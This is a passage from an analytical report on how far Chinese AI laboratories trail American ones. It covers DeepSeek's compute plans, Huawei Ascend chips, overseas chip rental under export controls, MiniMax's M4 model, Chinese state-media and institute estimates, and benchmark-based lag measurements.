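| 10% | 20 months | 12 months |
| 20% | 14 months | 6 months |
| 29% | 11 months | 3 months |

Liang's targets are consistent with his starting point. A laboratory that is 18 months behind with 5% of the compute would be six months behind with 20% and three months behind with 29%, if it kept its efficiency advantage. Keeping that advantage may be difficult for a company that publishes its methods and intends to keep doing so. The fourfold rate is also only a guess. At the slower rate of 1.68 times a year that Amodei mentions for better algorithms alone, a twentieth of the compute would mean a lag of almost six years, far longer than anyone's estimate.

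Reaching 20% would be the hard part. If American compute doubled in the meantime, DeepSeek would need eight times as many chips as in May, or 160,000 H100-equivalents. The extra 140,000 equal 56,000 GB300s, which its 50 billion yuan might just cover. But US companies can't normally sell those chips to China, Huawei couldn't make enough of its own, and Liang doubted that he could find even 20 billion yuan's worth of chips in a year. He gave no date for either target.

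Liang ruled out China overtaking the US across the board as long as American compute was greater by orders of magnitude, but he thought it might get ahead in a few carefully chosen areas. This is gloomier than Lin's estimate of a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead by some point between 2029 and 2031, though the two views are compatible if the chip shortage eases enough by then.

Liang didn't seem to think DeepSeek needed to lead. He expected large models to end up differing in cost, how early they came out and how pleasant they were to use, and he put cost first. He thought China would probably become the largest producer of AI, as it had in many other industries, and sell it more cheaply than anyone else. ChinaTalk reads the transcript the same way, with the US keeping its lead in ability for now while Chinese companies push down the price. A company that wins on cost can tolerate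 being six months late, though the delay would lose it a lot of money if Yao Shunyu is right that businesses will pay a large premium for the best model.

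## Huawei chips and rented overseas chips as ways round the limit

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expected to end 2026 with money he couldn't spend on Nvidia chips. Chinese laboratories can instead buy Huawei's Ascend chips or rent Nvidia chips abroad. DeepSeek has arranged to buy Ascends, and Moonshot AI has allegedly rented chips in Southeast Asia.

### Four Ascends for one GB300

In the leaked transcript of his May 2026 investor call, Liang says that four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips match one Nvidia GB300, but that they come two years later. He says Nvidia's similar GB200 came out in 2024, and he expected Huawei's 950 systems to ship in the second half of 2026. He thought Nvidia might be selling a newer generation by then.

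Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950 chips. At a ratio of four Ascends to one Nvidia Blackwell, they have the computing power of about 4,000 Blackwells, or about 10,000 H100s. That is half the computing power DeepSeek owned at the time.

Liang still told the investors that the order didn't mean much. He thought 16,000 Ascends could train a model of DeepSeek's current size but not the next one. He seems too pessimistic if raw speed is the only measure. Under the earlier assumptions for a model with 150 billion active parameters, 10,000 H100-equivalents would finish the final run in 78 days. But test runs would double that time, and new chips rarely reach their rated speed while engineers are still learning to program them. DeepSeek bought the chips mainly to help Huawei improve the software.

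Liang's exchange rate may overstate the power of Huawei's Ascend chip, but it is probably more accurate for training than MiniMax's lower estimate. MiniMax, which has adapted its newest model to a version of the chip called the 950DT, puts that version's computing power at 13% of a GB300's. At that rate, one GB300 equals nearly eight Ascends, and DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends would equal only about 2,100 GB300s. The two estimates probably refer to different number formats. The GB300 is exceptionally fast with 4-bit numbers, which laboratories use mostly for inference, and its lead is smaller with the longer numbers common in training.

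Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that the company's chips were one generation behind American ones, and that linking them into clusters could make up for the gap. A year later, Chinese engineers who spoke to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues for *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) put Huawei's chips about two generations behind, and one described them as "less than H100". That description fits Liang's rate, which counts an Ascend 950 as about 0.6 of an H100.

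Liang said it would be fine if Huawei's Ascend chips cost twice, or even three times, as much as Nvidia chips for the same work. But he would write off an Ascend over three years at most, compared with five for an Nvidia chip, because the Ascend would soon use too much electricity for the work it did. The table leaves out electricity and combines these figures with DeepSeek's pricing, under which a new machine pays for itself in ten months.

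| Chips bought for the same amount of work | Hardware cost per year of use | Months until they pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1 | 10 |
| Ascend, 50% dearer | 2.5 | 15 |
| Ascend, 100% dearer | 3.3 | 20 |
| Ascend, 200% dearer | 5 | 30 |

Even at three times the price, an Ascend pays for itself within its three-year life, which explains why Liang wasn't worried. But that holds only if DeepSeek can keep its own prices up. If a price war halved them, an Ascend at twice the price would take 40 months to pay for itself, so DeepSeek would lose money on it.

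### How 8,192 weaker chips can train one model

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting large numbers of them. In July 2026 it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a cluster that fills about 160 cabinets and links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. At four Ascend 950s to one GB300, a full cluster equals about 2,000 GB300s, and DeepSeek's allotment would fill two clusters.

Training suits this approach because a laboratory can divide the work among many chips. At each step, every chip or group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results and all apply the same change. The laboratory can give slower chips smaller batches.

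A cluster with more chips can lose more time exchanging results between them. Suppose each step takes eight seconds of calculation on either 2,000 GB300s or 8,000 Ascends. If the GB300s need one more second to exchange results and the Ascends need four, a step takes nine seconds on the GB300s and 12 on the Ascends. The Ascend cluster takes a third longer, although its chips have the same total computing power.

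Huawei tries to speed up the exchange of data between chips with a connection called UnifiedBus and a shared system of memory addresses, so that the cluster behaves more like one computer. Triolo, who wrote about the hardware for Graylin and colleagues, expects this to help most with mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's V3, which need a lot of communication between chips.

Linking chips does much less to make inference cheaper. Each token takes the same amount of calculation however many chips share it, and the owner has to buy and power four Ascends to do the work of one GB300. A big cluster can still serve many users at once, which is why Triolo thinks it will be useful for inference too.

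Electricity for Huawei's systems probably costs a lot. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's earlier 384-chip system used about 2.3 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's GB200 system. At that rate, a Chinese company would need 230 megawatts to match the computing power of a 100-megawatt American data centre. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use raises costs but doesn't prevent companies from building data centres.

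Kai-Fu Lee's 2025 claim that most Chinese chips couldn't train models well now looks out of date. In *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, Chi and Xu (2026) report that China Telecom trained its Xing4.1-Preview model entirely on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, the generation before the 950. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei adjusted the model to suit the chips, which sped up training by 15 to 30%. The delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. According to Triolo, Zhipu has also trained a version of its GLM-5.2 on Ascends.

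These models show that training on Chinese chips works, but not that it is competitive. Xing4.1-Preview has only 17 billion active parameters, while DeepSeek was already planning a model with 150 billion. The practitioners Graylin met in July said laboratories still trained their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips abroad. Huawei didn't plan to ship the full Atlas 950 until the fourth quarter, so nobody had yet trained a leading model on one.

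### One year for software, three or more for factories

Liang told the investors that within a year everyone would accept that software was no longer a reason to avoid Chinese chips. He was referring to the obstacle Yao Shunyu raised in January, that engineers have built their tools around Nvidia's chips and CUDA, the software that controls them. A laboratory that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite the small programs that carry out a model's core calculations.

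DeepSeek's way round this is a programming language called TileLang. The programmer describes how to cut a large calculation into small blocks, or tiles, and a program called a compiler turns this into instructions for a particular chip. Once someone has written a good compiler for Ascend, a laboratory can reuse most of its existing code. Liang said using TileLang reduced the hardware's speed by only 1 or 2% and made programming much faster. DeepSeek's staff still wrote all their TileLang code themselves, but the company had a project to get AI to write it.

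He also pointed out that CUDA has to support gaming chips, because Nvidia's AI chips developed from them. New AI chips have less and less in common with gaming hardware, so he thought compatibility with CUDA would matter less.

By December 2026, half the year covered by his forecast had passed, and the forecast looked good for inference. On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips. Chi and Xu report that DeepInfer produced 138 tokens a second for each user, with questions averaging 98,000 tokens. Huawei has also written a plug-in that lets vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, work on Ascend chips.

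Chi and Xu add that each Ascend card brought in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, one card would bring in about a million yuan a year, and 16,000 cards about $2.5 billion. In May, Liang had hoped selling access to DeepSeek's models might bring in a few hundred million dollars a year. The 118 yuan figure is therefore probably for a card running at full capacity rather than an average one.

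Progress on training software is harder to judge. Graylin counts the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips as a burden on top of the chip shortage. Engineers have less time to improve models when they have to rewrite code for Ascend chips.

Liang expected this software to improve largely because of the export controls. He said Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's if laboratories could buy Nvidia's normally, but since they couldn't, everyone had to make the Chinese ones work. This supports the argument that selling H200s to China would slow Huawei down. It doesn't show that the controls have been bad for the US, because American laboratories stay further ahead while that work goes on.

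Liang was less hopeful about factories. He expected a shortage of Chinese chips from 2026 through 2028, but didn't believe the shortage would still be holding China back in five years. Unlike copying software, making more chips takes new factories and machines that China can't freely import. Graylin's Chinese contacts thought usable domestic machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography were about five years away. Graylin also mentions congressional projections that China will be able to make a chip equal to the H200 in 2028, when the H200 will be about four years old.

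Triolo is more optimistic about the near future. He thinks SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is likely to expand its advanced production in Shanghai. He also thinks the memory maker CXMT will spend some of the money from its share sale on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its Ascend chips.

Published figures give only a rough ceiling on how many Ascends reach Chinese laboratories. Chi and Xu report that suppliers shipped about 2 million AI accelerators, including foreign ones, for data centres in the first half of 2026. If all of them had been Ascend 950s, they would have equalled 500,000 GB300s. The real figure must be much lower, because the 950 systems were not yet shipping.

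Who gets the chips may matter as much as how many Huawei makes. Chi and Xu put China's total "intelligent computing power" at 2,592 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) at the end of September, up 146% in a year. If this refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. In May, DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, less than 1% of that total.

Liang told the investors that the big internet companies received about ten times as many Ascend chips as DeepSeek did. Triolo expects the first users of the Atlas 950 to be Huawei itself, telecoms operators, state-owned companies and state-backed cloud services. Huawei could therefore double its output without giving the leading independent labs much more computing power.

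### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Renting chips overseas avoids most of these problems. A Chinese laboratory pays a foreign data centre by the hour to use its Nvidia chips over a network, and can run the CUDA code it already has. According to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

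Renting is also affordable. According to the Business Times, one B300, the chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems, cost $7.72 an hour to rent at the end of October and $7.19 later in November. At the lower price, the hypothetical laboratory's training run of 174,000 H100 chip-days would cost about $12 million. The run that Liang thought DeepSeek couldn't afford, with 800 billion active parameters, would take 50,000 chips for 56 days and cost about $480 million, compared with the $7.4 billion DeepSeek had raised.

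This suggests that DeepSeek could have afforded one such run on rented chips. Finding 50,000 of them to rent would have been much harder, and DeepSeek would still have needed months of tests before the run. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have also required a licence to supply Chinese companies with anything close to that many.

Asian data centres have started approaching American customers to replace the Chinese ones, according to a headline in The Business Times. The 7% fall in the rental price of a B300 is consistent with that, although rental prices can fall for other reasons, such as newer chips coming on the market.

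Losing rented overseas chips would hurt Chinese laboratories much more than gaining them would help American ones. Suppose Chinese laboratories have 100,000 chips, including 30,000 rented abroad, and American laboratories have a million. If the American laboratories rent those 30,000 instead, Chinese compute falls by 30% and American compute rises by 3%. The American advantage in compute grows from 10 times to about 15 times.

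In July, Triolo expected Chinese developers to get more access to advanced Nvidia chips abroad by the end of the year. He thought Moonshot would move smaller jobs to Ascends first and keep its main training runs on Nvidia unless the 950 proved reliable or the risk of losing Nvidia chips became unacceptable. The November rule may have brought that switch closer, possibly to before the Atlas 950 is ready for the main runs.

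### Longer waits between models

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing power, unnamed sources told The Business Times. It may not lose all of it, because existing suppliers can still apply for licences and smaller rentals remain possible. Moonshot also benefits if people believe the rule will hurt, if it hopes for a licence or for help from Beijing.

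A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's lag even if each new model were as close to the American frontier on release as before. If American progress is steady and each new Moonshot model matches the American frontier of six months earlier, the lag starts at six months and grows by a month every month until the next release.

| Time between releases | Lag on release day | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
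|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |

The average lag would grow by three months. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole, because DeepSeek, Alibaba or MiniMax might release a better model while Moonshot was still training its own. The effect would be larger if the lost chips also made each new model worse.

Ahmed's figure of up to nine months, published the day after The Business Times' report, equals the table's average for a six-month release cycle, quite possibly by coincidence. Ahmed presents it as a risk rather than a measurement, and links it to China's still-maturing chip technology as well as to the controls and the distillation crackdown. The figure is too imprecise to show how much of the lag comes from chips.

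Zhipu, now called Z.AI, shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of The Business Times' sources said the model, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, was late partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. The source thought the new chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

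On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, Chinese labs can partly make up for losing rented chips by making smaller models better, as DeepSeek did in 2025.

### Yan Junjie's 50 out of 100

MiniMax released its M4 model on 3 December 2026. Three days later its founder, Yan Junjie, told an audience in Shanghai that M4 was probably the best model in China but that his own team gave it only 50 out of 100. Chi and Xu report that he mainly blamed limited computing power. The score compares M4 with the model MiniMax thought it could have built, so it doesn't measure how far M4 is behind the best American model.

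The score was low partly because MiniMax had done less reinforcement learning than it wanted. M4 finished pre-training about two months before its release, and the team spent those two months on reinforcement learning. According to *直击MiniMax伙伴日*, in China's Securities Times (证券时报), Yan said this had used only 20% of the company's "whole" compute and that he wanted 50% for the next version. In MiniMax's own account, the figure is 20% of the compute for pre-training.

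The two versions imply different plans. Suppose M4 used 100 units of compute for pre-training and 20 for reinforcement learning, and the next model uses the same amount for pre-training. If Yan wants half as much reinforcement learning as pre-training, the next model needs 50 units for reinforcement learning, two and a half times as much as M4. If he wants reinforcement learning to be half of the total, it needs 100 units, five times as much as M4.

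Yan blamed chips for only part of MiniMax's difficulties. According to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026), he said the company's previous model, M3, had disappointed because only one department was working on language models. A laboratory with plenty of chips could have made the same mistake. He then put the whole company to work on M4 and rebuilt about 80% of its computing infrastructure.

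There is also some evidence that the final training run is a smaller obstacle than Liang suggested. 有机大橘子 (2026), a reviewer who tested M4 for two days, cites Anthropic in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* as saying that most of its Claude models in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. DeepSeek's chip stock from May could do that many in 145 days. But the 10²⁶ figure doesn't include research, and "most" may leave out Anthropic's biggest models.

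MiniMax designed M4, which has 66 billion active parameters out of 2.74 trillion, around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. As it writes, M4 reads only the parts of its record of earlier tokens that are most likely to matter. Chi and Xu put this at about 0.2% of the data, which would be about 2,000 tokens in a conversation of a million. MiniMax also shrank the record to a quarter of its size and moved most of it to solid-state drives, which are much cheaper than high-bandwidth memory but slower. To hide the delay, the system predicts which parts the model's next layer will need and fetches them while the current layer is still calculating.

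MiniMax says M4 produces three times as much output on a Huawei 950DT as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 does on a GB300, when both generate 100 tokens a second for each user. This is impressive because the Huawei chip has half the GB300's memory and 13% of its computing power. But the comparison is between different models as well as different chips, so the result is not evidence that the Huawei chip is faster. M4 would presumably run faster on a GB300.

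Yan cited a 55-fold gain in "overall efficiency" in two months. Chi and Xu don't define it further, but they connect it with M4's selective reading and its use of solid-state drives. Both mainly save compute and memory when the model is running, so the number most likely measures how much output MiniMax gets from each chip, compared with M4 as it ran just after pre-training.

MiniMax's more detailed figures are much smaller. M4 processes a user's input 4.48 times as fast as the previous version and generates its answer eight times as fast. Every answer involves both steps, so the overall speedup must lie between those two numbers. Reaching 55 times would require another seven- to twelvefold gain, perhaps from serving more users on each chip. The figures also use different baselines, so they may not be comparable.

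Running the model faster helps reinforcement learning, because the model has to write huge numbers of practice answers, but it does little for pre-training. MiniMax therefore doesn't now have 55 times as much effective compute. In the example with 100 units for pre-training and 20 for reinforcement learning, dividing the 20 units by 55 would cut the total by only 16%. The speedup helps far more if MiniMax uses it to do more reinforcement learning, as Yan intends.

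Users may benefit less than MiniMax does from the compute saved on each token. 有机大橘子 found M4 cheap for its size, but its reasoning ran so long that making a single web page often took ten minutes or more. The extra tokens use up some of the saving.

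## What state-linked analysts and official media say

Academics, government institutes and state newspapers in China also write about the gap, but few estimate it in months. Most say it is narrowing, and some say it matters less than people think. Interviews with professors and most opinion pieces express personal views. A report published in an institute's name carries more weight, but only policy documents and leaders' speeches set out the government's position.

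### Higher costs first, better chips later

Cai Cuihong, the Fudan professor who pointed out what Moonshot had conceded about Kimi K3, gave one of the fullest accounts of the US lead in an August 2026 interview. Cai thinks Chinese models still trail the best American ones but takes K3 as a sign that the gap is narrowing. Cai does not estimate the gap in months. The interview appeared in Chinese on 10 August, and the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, published an English version two days later.

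Cai expects continued American pressure to affect China in stages. In the short term, Chinese companies would pay more. In the medium term, they would have a stronger reason to develop substitutes. In the long term, the pressure could reshape the whole ecosystem of chips, software and models, and Chinese AI might make a leap in ability only after that. Cai gives no dates and says none of this is automatic.

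The higher costs have arrived. In November 2026 the Chinese journalist 李炤锋 reported that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost more than 20 million yuan in China, five times the price at the start of the year, and that buyers couldn't find a steady supply even at that price. That is about $370,000 a chip, enough to rent a B300 abroad for nearly six years at that month's rate. Substitution has also begun, with Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's software for them. But Liang Wenfeng expected Chinese chips to stay scarce through 2028, so laboratories may have to wait two more years before substitutes ease the shortage much.

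Cai also warns that pressure could entrench the gap if China responds only with duplicated projects or poor substitutes. There are already signs of duplication. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS, a Chinese software system for running models on different chips, supports 35 AI chips from 21 makers. They present this as progress, and FlagOS does save programmers a lot of work, but 21 chipmakers is a lot for a country with so little advanced manufacturing capacity to share among them.

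China's AI chips may also be spread too thinly across data centres. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a joint survey by the Party journal Qiushi and the government-backed CCID Research Institute, counted 42 Chinese clusters of at least 10,000 chips each, or at least 420,000 chips in total. Liang thought that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 200,000 Ascend 950s. If all the chips were that good, which they aren't, the 42 clusters would have enough for two such runs. But a single cluster of 10,000 would take 20 times as long, or about three years instead of 56 days. Clusters of that size don't help much with training the largest models, but they are still useful for experiments and for serving users, so building 42 of them isn't necessarily a mistake.

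### From scarcity to diffusion

Cai's most ambitious claim is that competition is moving from scarcity to diffusion. Countries would still compete over who has the most capable model and the chips to build it, but also over how quickly each new ability spreads, how many people and companies use it, and whose software and standards they adopt.

Faster adoption could make a lag in models much less important. Suppose a Chinese model reaches some level of ability nine months after an American one. If American companies take 24 months to put the new ability into wide use and Chinese companies take 12, China would reach wide use 21 months after the American model reached that level, three months before the US.

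Nobody has measured those adoption times, but it is plausible that Chinese companies are quicker. Paul Triolo, the consultant who wrote about Huawei's clusters, thinks Chinese businesses may be deploying AI faster than American ones (Zheng, 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*).

Government policy also stresses adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan's targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Gong Ke, a professor at Nankai University, told the World Economic Forum that the document mentions neither AGI nor chips, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. He said the government understands why both matter but puts more emphasis on adoption.

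Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, describes the same difference as two paths to AGI. Lu's essay is in a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Lu writes that the US takes a "model-centric path", concentrating resources on ever more capable models, while China treats AI as infrastructure to build into the whole economy. Lu thinks the American path risks getting stuck if its one method stops working. He sees the Chinese path as more stable, but says it takes a lot of coordination and nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough. Lu doesn't say which path is better and gives no figure for China's lag.

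The argument is convenient for a country that is behind in models, though that doesn't make it wrong. It is strongest for uses where last year's models are good enough, such as customer service. It is much weaker for scientific research, cyberattacks or building the next AI model, where being nine months late could mean someone else has already made the discovery or found the security hole. If Yao Shunyu is right about business customers, it is also weaker for much office work.

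Diffusion needs chips as well. At the end of March 2026, Guo and colleagues put China's "intelligent computing power" at 1,882 exaflops, which is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents if they mean 16-bit calculations. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 1,000 tokens a second per chip, those chips could produce about 164 trillion tokens a day, enough for more than 100 short answers for everyone in China. But if an agent doing office work all day used 2 million tokens, the same chips could run only 82 million agents, with nothing left for training, while China's workforce is more than 700 million. Many agents will need fewer tokens or smaller models, so the AI+ targets may still be achievable, but a shortage of chips could hold back adoption as well as research.

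Cai seems to recognise this, saying later in the interview that the abilities of large models spread easily while chips, compute, data and platforms remain scarce. Any company can download a good Chinese model but still needs chips to run it.

It is also unclear whether China is ahead in diffusion outside its own borders. 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a June commentary, estimates that Chinese models need one to two more years to catch up in agents for long and complex programming jobs, but two to four years to win steady use by companies around the world. It attributes the longer delay mainly to trust and to rules shaped by geopolitics. On those figures, China is further behind in worldwide business adoption than in the models themselves. These are one commentator's personal estimates, but Cai also says foreign buyers worry about data security and intellectual property.

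Even the most popular measure of diffusion, the share of open-model downloads, varies a lot between sources. Guo and colleagues give Chinese models 17.1% of worldwide downloads in 2025. The June commentary, citing the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives them about 41% over the past year. The different periods probably don't explain the whole gap. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a company may serve millions of people from one download, and people may download models they never use.

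By December, some Chinese commentators were doubting the optimistic view that models were becoming a commodity and that competition would move to applications. 祁瑞峰, an AI entrepreneur, said American companies seemed to be pulling away again in the second half of 2026.

### Seven months, 2.7% and two "iteration cycles"

In March 2026 Luo Zhiheng, chief economist of the brokerage Yuekai Securities, wrote that the US led by roughly seven months in frontier language models. Luo also put the US share of the world's intelligent computing power at 75% and China's at 15%. These figures come from the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), so some caveats may be missing.

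Luo's figures for compute and the lag are at least consistent with each other. Luo's shares imply that China has a fifth as much compute as the US. In the earlier check of Liang's targets, with a fifth of the compute and equally good methods, China would be 14 months behind. For the lag to be seven months, as Luo estimates, Chinese methods would have to be about 2.2 times as efficient as American ones, which is close to the 2.5 times assumed for DeepSeek in that check. Luo's estimate is also within Kai-Fu Lee's usual range of six to nine months.

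In a May 2026 article in Qiushi, Yu Xiaohui wrote that leading Chinese companies and research teams often match or overtake others on key technologies within one or two "iteration cycles". Yu is president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. According to CAICT, the cycle for top models has shrunk from months to weeks since 2024.

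Yu's statement is too vague to count as an estimate of the overall lag. Taken literally, it would mean a lag of weeks. If a cycle lasts six weeks, two cycles are less than three months, which is shorter than nearly every estimate from the heads of Chinese laboratories. If Yu meant major releases, and those come every six months, two cycles are a year. Yu was also writing about "key technologies", not whole models, and a laboratory can copy one technique long before it can match the rest of a rival's model.

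Yu's article gives only part of Yu's view on chips. In a 2026 review of China's information technology industry, Wu Hequan, Yu and colleagues list lagging production processes for advanced chips, a shortage of domestic core components and dependence on foreign high-end software as weaknesses. This is consistent with Yu's article, because Chinese teams can copy a method quickly and still lack the chips to use it on a large scale.

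申 and 董 (2026), two researchers at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute, wrote in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* that the best Chinese and American models were only 2.7% apart in overall performance, and concluded that the two countries were running side by side. The figure comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and was at least four months old when the article appeared in China Daily on 18 August.

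The 2.7% difference can't be compared with Luo's seven months without knowing how fast the best American models' scores are rising. A 2.7% gain would take them about three months if their scores rise by 10% a year, but almost 11 months if the scores rise by only 3% a year because the test is nearly solved.

Other institutes describe the countries' positions in general terms. In January 2026 CCID's think tank placed China's AI industry in the world's "first tier", without ranking the countries in it. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026) describes a new contest between data centres that use gigawatts of power, but doesn't rank the countries either. A June report by the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies is more direct, saying that the US keeps a strong advantage through its concentration of talent, capital, compute and models, and has 57% of the world's top AI researchers.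 The report is meant to help Chinese companies expand abroad, so the institute had little reason to flatter China.

| Source, 2026 | Type of text | Estimate or description of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Luo, in Caixin, March | Personal view | About seven months |
| Guo and colleagues, April | Institute and Party journal survey | "Continuously narrowing", level or ahead in some fields |
| Yu, May | Signed article by the head of a state institute | One or two iteration cycles for key technologies |
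| Lu, in Xiao and colleagues, June | Essay in an institute's collection | Different paths, no lag given |
| Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, June | Institute report | Strong US advantage |
| Cai, August | Personal view | Still behind, but narrowing |
| 申 and 董, August | Signed opinion article | 2.7% in performance, from Stanford |

### Official media and the "chasm"

State newspapers don't give a consistent account of the gap between the US and China. In April, Cheng (2026) wrote in China Daily's *Report affirms China's AI rise* that Stanford's index signalled the end of a long-assumed US lead, although the US had invested 23 times as much. Less than six weeks later, the same newspaper published Wang (2026), *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation*, in which economists said the US still led in frontier research, large models and computing power. Cai points out that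 the 23-fold figure counts only private investment. It leaves out much of the Chinese government's spending, so it makes China's progress look cheaper than it was.

That same spring, Science and Technology Daily published Qi (2026), *Chinese Large Models Lead Global Innovation*. In August, the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) was more cautious, reporting that China was still trying to catch up in some technologies and didn't have enough computing power.

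Some of the boldest phrases are weaker claims in context. In China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote that Kimi K3 had reinforced "a growing perception that China is no longer merely catching up". Xiao was describing a perception, in an article marked as a personal view, and went on to call the question of who is winning incomplete. President Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in July carries far more authority, but the parts that Xiao and Zheng report cover safety, open source and global rules, not how far China is behind.

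The contrast is sharper on chips. In December, Chi and Xu wrote in the Global Times that models such as China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview had been trained on Chinese hardware, and that ByteDance had finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, told them these examples showed that Chinese models could now be trained on Chinese chips at scale.

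In June, the business writer 谢泽锋 compared the shortage of high-end chips to a deep chasm across the AI race, and wrote that the difference in compute was the root of the difference between Chinese and American models. 谢泽锋 also wrote that Chinese chips could do only minor tasks in training. TMTPost and the technology site DoNews carried the article, which DoNews labelled the author's personal view.

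"Odd jobs" was already too harsh. The same article mentions that Zhipu had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware in January, and Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips the month the article appeared. The Global Times article shows that Chinese chips can train large models, but it doesn't refute the main argument, because 谢泽锋 was asking whether China has enough good chips to catch up. Chi and Xu don't compare any of the models they list with the best American ones, and they open with MiniMax's complaint about limited compute.

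The official figures are also fairly consistent with a very large US lead in compute. 谢泽锋 writes that Google has the equivalent of 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's AI compute, and that the US controls more than 70% of high-end chips. Together, these figures imply a US total equivalent to roughly 14 million H100s. The 1,882 exaflops that Guo and colleagues present as a "scale advantage" would be about a seventh of that. 谢泽锋 gives a similar ratio, saying that China has an eighth as many high-end chips available as the US.

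The article also contains a ratio much more favorable to China. It cites CAICT as estimating 2,400 exaflops for the US and 1,053 for China in early 2025, which would give China 44% of American compute. This is hard to believe, because 2,400 exaflops is about 2.4 million H100s, half of what the article gives Google alone about a year later. The Chinese figure may also have the wrong date. The growth that Chi and Xu report implies that China had about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025, so if both dates are right, Chinese compute barely grew for most of that year.

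谢泽锋 also reports an estimate from Kai-Fu Lee, who apparently told the Wall Street Journal that the US led by about 15 months, measured against top models such as Claude Fable 5. That is longer than any lag Lee gave for leading Chinese models in his other interviews, and more than twice the six months he mentioned by September. The release of Kimi K3 in between could explain much of the drop. The report is second-hand, but it makes Lee's estimates for 2026 look even less consistent.

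Not all the researchers who spoke to 李炤锋 in November described a very large gap. One at a large company said there were enough chips for now, though not enough to let AI carry out its own research. This researcher often ran small tests on the older H20, because such tests would use only about 40% of a newer chip's capacity. A researcher at an independent laboratory sometimes spent half a day arguing for one or two servers. This researcher thought the laboratory could probably pool its chips to train one new model, but would have no second run in parallel if that one failed.

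## How the estimates compare with outside measurements

Luo Zhiheng's estimate of seven months matches the average lag that Epoch AI, an American research group, has measured since 2023. Every model that led Epoch's index in that time came from the US, and Chinese models were four to 14 months behind. In May 2026, US government testers put the lag at about eight months. Kai-Fu Lee's usual range of six to nine months fits these measurements well. Liang Wenfeng's estimate of one to two years looks too long, unless he was counting unreleased American models.

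### How a score becomes a number of months

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The scores rarely match, because models come out weeks or months apart and each one jumps ahead of the last. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways around this: count from the American model scoring just below the Chinese one, count from the one scoring just above it, or fit smooth lines to the scores and compare those.

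The choice matters a lot for DeepSeek's R1, which scored 139.3 when it came out in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 the previous September, and o1 had scored 142.7 in December. R1 was 4.3 months behind counting from o1-mini and 1.1 months behind counting from o1. Drawing a straight line between the two American models' scores gives 2.9 months, close to the three months Lee mentioned in March 2025.

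Each score is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives R1's score a margin of error of roughly two points either way. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a two-point error would change the estimated lag by nearly two months. The average lag over several years is much more reliable than the lag for any one model.

The lag also grows whenever Chinese laboratories go a while without releasing a better model. In July 2025 a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had four months earlier. In December DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was by then more than eight months old. The security company Recorded Future estimated the lag at three to six months in May 2025, between the releases of R1 and the new Qwen3, when China was doing unusually well.

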